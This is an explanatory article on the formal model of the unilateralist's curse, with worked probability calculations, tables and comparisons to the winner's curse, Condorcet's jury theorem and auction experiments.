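# The formal model of the unilateralist's curse and what makes it severe

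## What situation does the model describe?

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people, groups or states can each carry out the same action alone, and the action would affect them all. If each acts on a private judgment of whether the action would do good, harmful actions happen too often, even among people who mean well, because the most favourable judgment determines whether the action happens. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the problem its standard model. In one of its opening examples, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers the matter separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that it would do more good than harm and releases the aerosols.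 The average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

The twentieth state's scientists may be as good as anyone's, and nothing in the story makes the state greedy or careless. But the effects of changing the world's climate are hard to predict, so twenty separate forecasts will differ. If the true balance of costs and benefits is somewhat bad, one or two of the forecasts may still come out positive. A vote would have rejected the project nineteen to one, but it goes ahead because any one state can start it alone. The number of actors able to do so may even be greater than twenty. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that most cities should be able to afford such a project, though he doubts that any city would start one over the objections of the rest of the world.

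### From an estimate to a probability

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, there are N actors, each a person, group or state that can carry out the same action alone. The action's true value to everyone, V*, is positive if the action does more good than harm and negative if it does net harm. V* is the same whichever actor goes ahead. No actor knows V*, but each has an estimate of it, which equals V* plus an error. The errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error would not help an observer predict the others. An actor acts if its estimate is above zero and does nothing if its estimate is below zero. A mistaken action occurs when V* is negative and at least one actor goes ahead.

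"Worth to everyone" refers to the common good. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) explain that the common good depends in part on the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals. They leave open how to combine one person's wellbeing with another's, and whether its distribution matters. This vagueness matters little here, since the arithmetic requires only a single positive or negative number. The action does not have to be permanent. If others can undo it, they expect a milder form of the problem: people waste resources on reversing mistakes, some of the damage happens before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may end up in a wasteful tug-of-war.

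To calculate a probability from this set-up, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that statisticians use for quantities that many small influences push up or down. Under this curve, small errors are common and large ones rare, and an overestimate is exactly as likely as an underestimate of the same size. The standard deviation, written σ, measures the width of the curve, which here is the noise in the actors' estimates. About 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95% within two.

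The model also uses the cumulative distribution function, F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is x or lower. F(0) is 0.5 because half of all errors are negative. With σ = 1, F(1) is 0.841 and F(2) is 0.977.

Now take one actor and an action with V* = −1, and let σ = 1. The actor's estimate is −1 plus an error, so it comes out above zero only if the error is larger than 1. The chance of an error of 1 or less is F(1), or 84.1%. That leaves 15.9% for the larger errors, and 15.9% is therefore the chance that this actor mistakes a harmful action for a good one. In general, when V* is negative, the chance p that a given actor acts is

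p = 1 − F(−V*).

An actor has to make a larger error to mistake a worse action for a good one. The same formula gives a 30.9% chance of that mistake at V* = −0.5 and a 2.3% chance at V* = −2. The units of value are arbitrary, so setting both the harm and the noise to 1 means only that the harm equals one standard deviation of the actors' errors.

With more actors the question becomes whether any of them errs. A given actor holds back with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and in every other case somebody acts. The chance P of a mistaken action is therefore

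P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

With two actors and V* = −1, P is 1 − 0.841², or 29.2%. This is nearly double the figure for one actor, and P keeps rising as N grows.

Now suppose V* is +1, so that the action is as good as it was bad in the previous example. Each actor has a 15.9% chance of wrongly holding back, but the group misses out only if both do, which has a probability of 0.159 × 0.159, or about 2.5%. The same two actors, whose individual errors favour neither side, therefore wrongly take a bad action 29.2% of the time but wrongly pass up an equally good one only 2.5% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as a bias of the group towards action, which is accurate, although no member of the group has that bias.

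### What the set-up leaves out

The model deliberately leaves out much of what goes wrong when states or scientists act alone, most obviously self-interest. Bostrom and colleagues note that an actor seeking private gain can do harm in two ways: the action may benefit the actor while hurting others, or the actor may overestimate the private gain. In the model, everyone wants the action to happen if and only if it is good for all. The curse still arises, so appealing to better motives would not remove it.

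The actors also agree about what counts as good. There is one V*, and they differ only in their estimates of it. Real states might want different global temperatures, and then one of them could release aerosols on a perfectly accurate forecast and still wrong the other nineteen. The model excludes such conflicts of values. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, a technical companion to the main paper, states explicitly that all actors have identical preferences over outcomes.

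The model also leaves out biased judgment. Errors average zero, so a typical actor is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. If actors tended to overrate their own projects, even one acting alone could easily launch something harmful, but Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem that adds to the risk. A general bias towards caution could offset the curse, and might do so rather well for some range of group sizes, though they suspect that this seldom happens. Even then, the offset would eventually fail as the group grew, because each added actor raises the risk so long as some errors are large enough to make a bad action seem worthwhile.

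The actors then decide without pooling their evidence, arguing, or seeing one another decline. In the aerosol example, the reader knows that nineteen governments refused, but the twentieth government does not, so it cannot take their refusals as a warning.

Suppose instead that the twenty states shared their estimates and acted only if the average was above zero. Independent errors largely cancel when averaged, so the standard deviation of the average of twenty estimates is 1 divided by the square root of 20, or about 0.22. For an action with V* = −1, the average would be positive roughly four times in a million. The group has the same evidence in both situations, but it goes by its average estimate in one and its highest in the other. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the true value, while its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. Bostrom and colleagues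 therefore call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why the collective judgment of a large group tends to be right when each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent.

Finally, the model leaves out the actors' reasoning about one another. Its actors are naive, meaning that each acts whenever their estimate is above zero and ignores that others could act too. An actor who thought about the others would realise that deciding to act makes a difference only if everyone else has declined, and that in such a case the lone favourable estimate is probably too high. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formal result but objects that people often repeat it without mentioning that it assumes naive actors. Bostrom and colleagues do discuss more reflective actors, who require a higher estimate before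 they act, but the formula for P above assumes naive actors with a threshold of zero.

### The winner's curse

The idea comes from the study of auctions. In the early 1970s three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, noticed that companies which had won auctions for US oil leases were earning surprisingly low returns. UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020) explains that the highest bid reflected the most optimistic estimate of the oil in the ground, while the truth probably lay closer to the average estimate. Because of this effect, known as the winner's curse, a company could lose money on the tracts it won even if its geologists' estimates were right on average over all the tracts they surveyed. It tended to win the tracts they had overrated.

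Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, recommends a classroom demonstration in which the teacher fills a jar with coins, counts them, and auctions the jar to the class. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will be above it. The demonstration is useful because it shows that someone can overpay even when the class as a whole bids cautiously.

The economist Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics, worked out the theory for objects with a common value. The Nobel committee, quoted by Social Science Space, defines a common value as one that is uncertain beforehand but in the end is the same for everyone, such as the volume of minerals in a particular area. Wilson told Marketplace (2020) that "the one who overestimates it the most is the one most likely to win." He also showed why rational bidders bid less than their own best estimate.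 As Thaler observes, the curse would disappear if all bidders did this correctly. But the correct bid is hard to work out, and whether real bidders manage it is an empirical question.

V* is a common value in this sense, and the actors estimating it are in the same position as the oil companies. The difference, according to Bostrom and colleagues, is that a bidder tries to buy only if the purchase will be good for the bidder, while an actor in their model tries to act only if the action will be good for everyone. The mistake arises in the same way, because the highest of several estimates decides the outcome, but different parties bear the loss. A company that overpays for a lease loses its own money, while the aerosols cool all twenty countries, including the nineteen that judged correctly. An auction also normally produces a winner even if every bidder has underestimated the prize, whereas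 in the unilateralist's case the highest estimate has no effect unless it is above zero.

The same formula, with the sign reversed, applies when any one actor can block an action. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution.

### How the paper came about

The model came out of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, and circulated for some years before the journal article appeared. Armstrong's companion report of 2012, which cites the main paper as "in preparation", proves that if identical actors who cannot communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by deviating alone. On 27 December of that year, Sandberg (2012) described "our paper" in *Unilateralist*, a message to the Extropy mailing list. In the model he described, noise is normally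 distributed and one actor is enough to trigger the action. He added that he enjoyed the conclusion intellectually but did not like it, since he would rather strike out gloriously alone than defer to a consensus.

The Oxford Martin School lists the working paper under January 2013. The journal *Social Epistemology* received the manuscript in November 2014, accepted it in June 2015 and put it online on 26 January 2016. By then the authors had added examples, including gene drives (a technique for spreading an altered gene through a wild population) and the Security Council vetoes. They had also cut a discussion of whether their advice would have silenced Galileo, an implication they had called embarrassing in the working paper. They did not change the formulas for p and P.

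## How fast does the chance of a mistaken action grow with the number of actors?

In the formula P = 1 − (1 − p)^N, the term (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody acts, and each additional actor multiplies it by 1 − p. When V* = −1 and σ = 1, that factor is 0.841, so the chance that nobody acts falls from 84.1% with one actor to 70.8% with two and 59.6% with three.

The journal article has a lower-case p on the left of the formula, the same letter as for a single actor. This is a misprint, since the working paper by Bostrom and colleagues has a capital P.

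The table continues the count for V* = −1 and σ = 1 (the last column, in percentage points, comes from the unrounded figures):

| Actors (N) | Nobody acts | Mistaken action (P) | Added by the last actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9 |
| 2 | 70.8% | 29.2% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59.6% | 40.4% | 11.2 |
| 4 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 9.4 |
| 5 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 17.8% | 82.2% | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0.6 |

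Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability grows rapidly at these settings, "passing 50% for just four agents". Their formula gives 49.9% for four actors, and the probability passes 50% only with a fifth. The difference doesn't affect their argument, and four actors would be enough if the harm were 0.998 instead of 1.

The bottom row applies to the twenty states of the aerosol example if releasing the particles would do harm equal to one standard deviation of their forecasting errors. At least one state would almost certainly go ahead, but the example's nineteen-to-one split would be unusual. On average, 3.2 of the twenty states would have a favourable estimate, and exactly one would in only 12% of cases. If the harm were two standard deviations, P, the chance that at least one state acts, would be 36.9%, and in about four-fifths of the mistaken actions only one state would be in favour.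 Exactly one state in favour is therefore more likely when the harm is two standard deviations than when it is one.

### Steady growth, then flattening

With two actors, the formula multiplies out to P = 2p − p². The 2p is the sum of the two actors' chances, and subtracting p² corrects for counting twice the cases in which both would act. When p is small, p² is tiny, so P is close to 2p. Similarly, P for N actors is close to N times p, as long as N times p is small.

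A given actor mistakes a much worse action, with V* = −3, for a good one only 0.135% of the time. For ten actors, N times p is 1.35% and P is 1.34%. For a hundred, the figures are 13.5% and 12.6%. For a thousand, N times p is 135%, which cannot be a probability, while P is 74.1%. N times p is the average number of actors with a favourable estimate, here 1.35. One such actor is enough to do the harm and additional ones make no difference, so P falls further behind N times p as the group grows.

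To find the group size at which a mistaken action becomes as likely as not, set (1 − p)^N equal to one half and take logarithms:

N = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The number of actors needed for even odds is 4.01 for V* = −1, so four actors fall just short. It is 30.1 for V* = −2 and 513 for V* = −3. When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost the same as p, so the number needed is roughly 0.69 divided by p. If each actor has a 1% chance of misjudging an action, the odds are even at about 69 actors.

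These group sizes grow much faster than the harm does. If the noise stays the same, an action three times as harmful requires a group about 128 times as large before the odds that someone takes it are even. The risk is therefore hard to judge from the number of actors without also knowing how likely each one is to err.

Adding an actor changes the outcome only if everyone already in the group holds back and the newcomer errs. With N actors already present, the chance of that is (1 − p)^N × p, which shrinks as N grows. At V* = −1, the second actor adds 13.3 percentage points to P, while the twentieth adds 0.6, because in 96.2% of cases at least one of the other nineteen would act anyway. Bostrom and colleagues apply their model to the press, where the chance of publication rises with the number of journalists who have access to a damaging secret. On these figures, the second journalist to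 learn the secret adds far more risk than the twentieth.

Whether twenty is a large group in this sense depends on p. The risk added by each new actor halves with every four actors at V* = −1, but only with every 513 at V* = −3. These are also the group sizes at which the odds of a mistaken action are even. At V* = −3, the twentieth actor still adds 97% as much risk as the first.

This affects how much it helps to limit the number of actors. At V* = −1, persuading one of twenty states to give up its aerosol programme lowers P only from 96.8% to 96.2%, which would hardly justify the diplomatic effort. Sixteen states would have to give up their programmes to bring P just below 50%. At V* = −3, cutting the group from twenty to ten lowers P from 2.7% to 1.3%, and each state that drops out lowers it by about the same amount.

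### Does P always approach certainty?

In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P rises towards 1 as N grows, never decreasing, unless F(−V*) = 1. F(−V*) is the chance that a given actor holds back. If it is below 1, F(−V*)^N approaches zero as N grows, so P approaches 1. If it equals 1, F(−V*)^N is also 1, and P is zero for a group of any size.

The exception arises when errors have an upper limit and the harm is greater than that limit. Suppose errors are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If an action has V* = −1.2, the highest possible estimate is −0.2, so even a million actors would all hold back. If V* = −0.8, each actor has a 10% chance of going ahead, and twenty actors produce a mistaken action 87.8% of the time. Under Bostrom and colleagues' main assumption, errors follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so the theorem covers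 every harmful action, however bad.

The theorem gives the value P approaches as the number of actors grows, but not how fast P approaches it. At V* = −5, each actor has about a three in ten million chance of acting mistakenly. P is therefore about six in a million for twenty states, and would reach one half at around 2.4 million actors. It is hard to establish whether real forecasting errors have an upper limit, but this makes almost no difference for an action that bad and a group that small.

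The theorem also assumes that all actors are equally fallible. If they are not, the chance that nobody acts is the product of their individual chances of holding back. Nineteen actors who each err 1% of the time, joined by one who errs 30% of the time, have a P of 42.2%, mostly because of the careless one. If each newcomer is more careful than the last, P need not approach 1. For example, if the actors' chances of erring are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, P stays below one half however many join. P approaches 1 only if actors who are not much better than the earlier ones keep joining. This may be a mild assumption for a technology that gets cheaper over time, since late adopters could well have less expertise than the pioneers.

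### The highest of N estimates

The highest estimate also explains why P grows and then flattens. At least one estimate is above zero exactly when the highest one is. Each estimate is V* plus an error, so the highest estimate is V* plus the highest error. P is therefore the chance that the highest of N errors exceeds the harm, and its growth depends on how much the highest error tends to rise as actors join.

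The highest of N errors is x or lower only if all N errors are, which has probability F(x)^N. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, uses this to study a related problem, the disappointment that follows when someone picks the option with the highest estimate. He shows that the highest error has a lower probability density than a single error below a certain point and a higher density above it. With twenty actors and σ = 1, that point is 1.05. Adding actors therefore tends to raise the highest estimate, which decides the outcome, even though no individual becomes more optimistic.

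Ben-Haim also reproduces the averages that Smith and Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse, published in 2006. For independent normal errors with σ = 1, the highest error averages 0 with one actor, 0.56 with two, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty. Going from one actor to three raises the average by 0.85, while going from three to ten raises it by only 0.69.

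At V* = −1, the most optimistic of four actors has an average estimate of 0.03, just above zero, but P is still just below one half. This is because the highest error is occasionally very large, which pulls its average above its median, the value it exceeds half the time. P exceeds one half only when the median highest error is larger than the harm, which is 1 here, and for four actors that median is 0.998.

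For larger groups, mathematicians use a rule of thumb: the average of the highest error grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N). A machine-learning paper, *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), contains a short proof that the average can never be greater than this. Choose any positive number δ and compute e^(δ × error) for each actor. The largest of these N numbers belongs to the highest error, and it cannot exceed the sum of all N. For a normal error, each number averages e^(σ²δ²/2), so the sum averages N times that. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ then shows that the highest error averages at most

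ln N / δ + σ²δ / 2.

Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, justifies taking the logarithm at that point. The ceiling is lowest at δ = √(2 ln N) / σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2 ln N). The argument doesn't assume that the actors' errors are independent, so the ceiling also holds for actors who share some of their errors.

As an estimate, however, the rule is poor for groups of the size that usually matters here. With σ = 1 it gives 1.18 for two actors, about double the true 0.56, and 2.45 for twenty, where the true average is 1.87. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper in probability theory, gives a correction to subtract when errors are independent and σ = 1:

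(ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln N),

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For twenty actors this lowers the estimate to 1.94, which is much closer. For such groups one does better to use the exact averages and keep the rule for its shape. That shape is not in doubt, since *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* also cites a floor for independent errors, σ√(ln N) / √(π ln 2), which grows at the same pace as the ceiling and is exact for two actors.

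The most optimistic actor's expected error, about σ√(2 ln N), grows very slowly with the number of actors. Doubling it requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 20 to 160,000. Even a fairly small group is therefore likely to include someone who mistakes a mildly harmful action for a beneficial one, but the group has to be enormous before the same is likely for an action whose value is several standard deviations below zero.

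### Why a majority improves as the group grows

Bostrom and colleagues describe Condorcet's jury theorem, the obverse of the curse, in terms of a group's average estimate. Condorcet's own 1785 result concerns majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem requires voters to be right or wrong independently of one another, each with the same chance, above one half, of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

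The majority's chance of being right approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes converges on each voter's chance of being right, so if that chance is above one half, the share eventually is too. The majority's chance can rise slowly when voters are only slightly better than random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority is right more than 80% of the time with at least 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, but this takes at least 71 voters if each is right 55% of the time.

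The actors in the unilateralist's model meet the competence condition automatically. Their errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so an actor who considers a harmful action is always more likely to hold back than to go ahead. At V* = −1, each actor is right 84.1% of the time. A majority vote of three actors wrongly approves the action in 6.8% of cases, but if any one of them can act alone, the chance of a mistaken action is 40.4%. With five actors, these figures are 3.1% and 57.8%, and with nine they are 0.7% and 78.9%.

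Both results depend on individuals erring independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the infallibility of very large groups untenable, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances that sometimes mislead many of them at once. The same doubt applies to the claim that P approaches certainty, since actors who err together give the group fewer separate chances to go wrong.

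The effect of adding actors depends on whether the rule requires support from a share of the group or from a fixed number of actors. At V* = −1, the share with a favourable estimate settles near 15.9% as the group grows. A rule that requires the support of half the group, or even a quarter, therefore becomes safe once the group is large enough. A rule that requires a fixed number of supporters, whether two or ten, eventually fails, because 15.9% of a large enough group exceeds that number. If releasing the aerosols took two states working together, at least two of the twenty would still be willing 84.9% of the time.

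## How does the size of the actors' errors change the result?

Most of the examples so far set the noise σ at 1 and varied the harm or the number of actors. An actor mistakes a harmful action for a good one when its error is larger than the harm, −V*. Dividing both quantities by σ doesn't change which is larger, and a normal error divided by its own standard deviation always follows the same curve, the one with σ = 1. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of that curve, the chance of a mistaken action is

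P = 1 − Φ(−V*/σ)^N.

V* and σ affect P only through their ratio, which is the harm measured in standard deviations of the actors' errors. An action with V* = −2 and σ = 2 is as likely to go ahead as one with V* = −1 and σ = 1, although it does twice the damage. The earlier results for V* = −2 and σ = 1 also hold for V* = −1 and σ = 0.5. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 at V* = −1 therefore raises the number of actors needed for even odds that the action goes ahead from about 4 to about 30.

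The table shows P for V* = −1 at several noise levels:

| Noise (σ) | One actor | Five actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 57.8% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 46.0% | 95.4% |

As the estimates become noisier, P for five actors rises toward 96.9% but never passes it. When σ is very large, the harm is tiny next to a typical error, so the error almost entirely determines whether an estimate is positive. Half of all errors are negative, so each actor has about a 50% chance of holding back, and the probability that all five do is about 2^−5, or 3.1%. For twenty actors the limit is 1 − 2^−20, about one in a million below 1.

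At that limit the true value no longer matters, so the five actors would also take a good action 96.9% of the time. With σ = 1, they take an action worth +1 in 99.99% of cases and one worth −1 in 57.8%. Larger errors therefore change the result mainly by making the group take bad actions more often.

A larger harm is harder to overlook if the actors' errors stay the same size, but not if the errors grow in proportion to the harm. If the typical error is always half the harm, P for five actors is 10.9% whether V* is −1 or −100. Armstrong gives a reason to expect large errors where the stakes are high. Extreme disasters are rare, so there is little data on them, and forecasts depend heavily on the forecaster's model. Different actors then reach very different views, and "the curse bites harder." His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. A virus could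 escape, or someone could use the published methods to make a weapon.

Such errors can come from misjudging a small probability. Suppose an experiment has benefits worth 1 and an accident would do harm worth 10,000. If the true chance of an accident is one in 2,000, the expected harm is 5 and V* is −4. A team that puts the chance at one in 20,000 estimates the value at +0.5 and goes ahead. Its probability is too low by a factor of ten, which is an easy mistake to make about an event nobody has observed.

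### Noise compared with numbers

The highest error in a group is, on average, proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the actors' errors, so doubling σ doubles it. Going from five actors to ten raises it by only about a third.

An auction experiment supports the same conclusion. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had 419 MBA students bid in 48 sealed auctions for collections of coins and paper clips. Each collection was worth $8, which the students did not know. Bazerman and Samuelson varied the number of bidders from 4 to 26. They also asked each student for a range that the student was 90% certain contained the value, and used the average width of these ranges to measure uncertainty. In the equation they fitted to the results, 20% more uncertainty raises the average winning bid by 43%, while 20% more bidders raise it by 5%.

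By the same equation, the average winner among only four bidders overpays by $2.83 for the most uncertain object, a pile of large paper clips. For the least uncertain object it takes about sixteen bidders before the average winner overpays at all. (The article has thirteen, which does not fit its printed coefficients.)

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The equation explains only 18% of the variation in winning bids. The average ranges for the four objects ran from $5.20 to $6.58, so the 20% increase, from $5.80 to $7.00, goes above the highest of them. The students also gave higher estimates for the objects they were less certain about, with a correlation of 0.74, so part of the 43% may come from higher estimates overall rather than a wider spread.

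Oil companies' behaviour suggests that the number of rivals matters less when errors are small. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding*, a study of offshore lease auctions, found that individual firms bid less when more firms competed for a parcel under great uncertainty. It found no such relationship in a sale where firms had bid before and already owned closely related tracts. One would expect sensible bidders to behave this way, since a firm with precise estimates has little overestimation to correct for, however many rivals it has.

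### Unequal actors

Actors who differ in skill have different values of σ. Consider four careful actors with σ = 0.5 and a careless one with σ = 2, all judging an action with V* = −1. Each careful actor holds back 97.7% of the time and the careless one 69.1%. Multiplying the five chances gives a 63.1% chance that all of them hold back, so P is 36.9%.

Most of that risk comes from the careless actor, who would go ahead 30.9% of the time if nobody else could act. Without the careless actor, the four careful ones have a P of only 8.8%. Twenty careful actors would also have a P of 36.9%, so the careless actor adds as much risk as sixteen careful ones. It adds as much as three careful actors at V* = −0.5 and about 5,450 at V* = −2, because a careful actor almost never makes an error large enough to go ahead at that value.

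Better information usually helps most when it goes to the worst-informed actor. Making all four careful actors infallible would lower P only from 36.9% to 30.9%. Halving the careless actor's noise would lower P to 23.3%, and reducing that noise to the others' level would lower P to 10.9%. In the aerosol example, giving a good climate model to the state with the poorest forecasts would help more than giving it to the state with the best, although states that rely on the same model would also share its errors.

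With two careless actors and three careful ones, P is 55.4%. Improving one of the careless actors to the careful standard lowers P by 18 percentage points, and improving the other lowers it by a further 26. The first improvement achieves less because the remaining careless actor often goes ahead anyway. A training programme may therefore look less worthwhile if it reaches only some of the careless actors.

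Some actors are too poorly informed for a modest improvement to help much. If the careless actor had σ = 20, halving its σ would lower P only from 52.6% to 50.8%, whereas removing its ability to act would lower P to 8.8%. A small percentage cut in σ reduces an actor's chance of a mistake by the most percentage points when σ equals the harm. If σ is much larger than the harm, the chance of a mistake is close to 50% both before and after the cut, and if σ is much smaller, the actor was already unlikely to make a mistake.

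The actors' average skill can be a poor guide to the risk. The group of four careful actors and one careless one has an average variance (σ²) of 1, the same as a group of five equal actors with σ = 1. At V* = −1 the equal group is more dangerous, with a P of 57.8% against 36.9%. At V* = −4 the unequal group has a P of 2.3% and the equal group only 0.016%. Nearly all the errors in the unequal group are small, but the careless actor occasionally makes a very large one, and only a very large error can make such a harmful action look good.

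### Rare large misjudgments

The same thing happens if every actor is usually accurate but occasionally goes badly wrong. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very large errors are much more common than under a normal curve. A standard example is the Student t distribution, which results from mixing normal curves of different widths in certain proportions. Lowering a number called its degrees of freedom makes its tails heavier.

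With 3 degrees of freedom and the errors scaled so that σ = 1, the chance that an actor's error exceeds a harm of h has a simple formula:

p = (1/π) × [arctan(1/h) − h/(1 + h²)],

with the angle in radians. For h = 4 this gives 0.31%, compared with 0.003% for normal errors. The table compares P for twenty actors under normal errors, under these heavy-tailed errors, and under errors that are equally likely to take any value within fixed limits. All three have σ = 1.

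| Harm (−V*) | Fixed limits | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 36.9% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0006% | 3.2% |

For the mildest harm, heavy tails make a mistake less likely. At the same variance, a distribution with more very large errors must have fewer moderate ones, and moderate errors are enough to make a mildly harmful action look good. At a harm of 4, moderate errors make no difference, because an actor goes ahead only after an error of more than four standard deviations. Heavy tails then raise P almost a hundredfold and lower the number of actors needed for even odds from about 21,900 to 225.

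The difference between normal and heavy-tailed errors matters more as the harm grows. Doubling the harm from 4 to 8 makes an individual mistake about fifty billion times rarer under normal errors, but only about eight times rarer under heavy-tailed ones. For the worst actions, an estimate of P therefore depends almost entirely on how often actors make extreme errors. This is hard to learn from their ordinary record, because a thousand routine forecasts may contain no error of the relevant size under either distribution.

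There is good evidence that expert errors are not normally distributed, at least in science. Bailey (2016) studied 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. He compared the differences between measurements of the same quantity with their reported uncertainties. Differences of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as normal errors would imply. A normal distribution would produce one in about 1.7 million comparisons, so at worst they occurred in roughly one in twenty. The differences fitted Student t distributions, often close to the Cauchy distribution (1 degree of freedom), which is the most extreme common case.

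In the University of Toronto's *Certainty in complex scientific research an unachievable goal*, Bailey attributes the excess to a tendency to underestimate the chance of significant abnormalities. This matters for the model because calculating P requires a value of σ, and the actors' own statements of their uncertainty are an obvious source. Measuring a physical quantity has a clearer target than judging whether an action would benefit everyone, and is easier to repeat, so it would be surprising if judgments of V* had lighter tails.

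A Cauchy distribution has no finite standard deviation, so it has no ratio of V* to σ. One can instead compare it with a normal distribution by matching the middle of the two curves. Suppose half of all Cauchy errors lie within 0.67 of zero, as they do for a normal distribution with σ = 1. If V* = −4, the probability P that at least one of twenty actors takes the action is about two-thirds with Cauchy errors and 0.06% with normal errors, although typical errors would look much the same in both cases.

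Bids for oil leases differ widely too. According to figures from Capen, Clapp and Campbell that Thaler cites, the highest serious bid for a tract is commonly five to ten times the lowest and can be a hundred times as high. In a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts and at least four times as much on 26%. Some low bids may come from firms hoping that nobody else will bid, so these ratios don't measure errors directly, but they suggest that experts often err by a factor rather than a fixed amount. A tenfold overestimate is off by nine times the true value, while a tenfold underestimate is off by only nine-tenths of it. If experts are estimating the benefit of an action, the largest errors will therefore be optimistic.

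### Noise and bias

So far the errors have averaged zero. Now suppose the actors' estimates are all too high or too low by b on average, so that each equals V* + b plus a normal error with mean zero. P is then 1 − Φ(−(V* + b)/σ)^N, and the actors behave as if the true value were V* + b.

Bostrom and colleagues note that an optimistic bias is dangerous even with a single actor. With a true value of V* = −1, a bias of b = 1.5 and noise of σ = 1, one actor goes ahead 69.1% of the time. Halving the noise raises this to 84.1%, because the actor's estimates cluster more tightly around +0.5 instead of the true value of −1. More precise evidence reduces the risk only if the bias is smaller than the harm.

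People able to act may often be optimistic about the action, even if the wider population has no bias. In discussing who should get a vote, Bostrom and colleagues mention that some actors may lack the means to act because they judged the action harmful and stopped developing those means. Those who still have the means will tend to be the ones who favored the action. Armstrong's account of the flu researchers also suggests bias. When critics challenged the work, the researchers relied on internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with closely aligned priorities, and they naturally defended their own field. More reviews of the same kind might reduce the noise but would not remove that bias.

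Pessimism has the opposite effect, much like a higher bar for acting. Suppose σ = 1 and all actors underestimate every action by 2 on average. A single actor is then far too cautious, taking an action worth −1 only 0.1% of the time but an action worth +1 only 15.9% of the time. In a group of 20, at least one actor takes the bad action 2.7% of the time and the good one 96.8% of the time, so at this size the bias and the curse largely cancel out. But pessimism only delays the growth of P, which reaches 93.3% for the bad action with 2,000 actors.

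The students in Bazerman and Samuelson's auctions were pessimistic in this sense. Their estimates averaged $5.13 for objects worth $8, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. The winners therefore lost $2.01 on average, but would have lost $4.88 if the objects had been worth only $5.13. Results varied considerably between auctions, and the expected winning bid was below $8 in 22 of the 48. Bazerman and Samuelson note that a few grossly inflated bids strongly influenced the results.

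## When do more actors do harm on average, and how much?

The chance of a mistaken action, P, counts a small blunder and a disaster alike. Multiplying the action's true value by the chance that somebody takes it gives an average cost or benefit. In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues write this expected payoff as

V* × (1 − F(−V*)^N).

With σ = 1, an action worth −1 has an expected payoff of −0.159 if one actor can take it and −0.578 if five can. For an action worth +1, the expected payoffs are 0.841 and 0.9999.

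The formula assigns a value of zero when nobody acts, but this is only a convention. Armstrong's 2012 companion report assigns one value to a world in which nobody acts and another to the same world if at least one actor does, and V* is the difference between them. If inaction lets the planet keep warming, the V* of the aerosols already includes the damage they would prevent.

### The costliest actions are moderately bad

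As an action gets worse, a mistake costs more but becomes less likely. The table shows the expected loss for σ = 1:

| Harm (−V*) | One actor | Five actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.421 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.578 | 0.968 |
| 1.5 | 0.100 | 0.438 | 1.124 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.217 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

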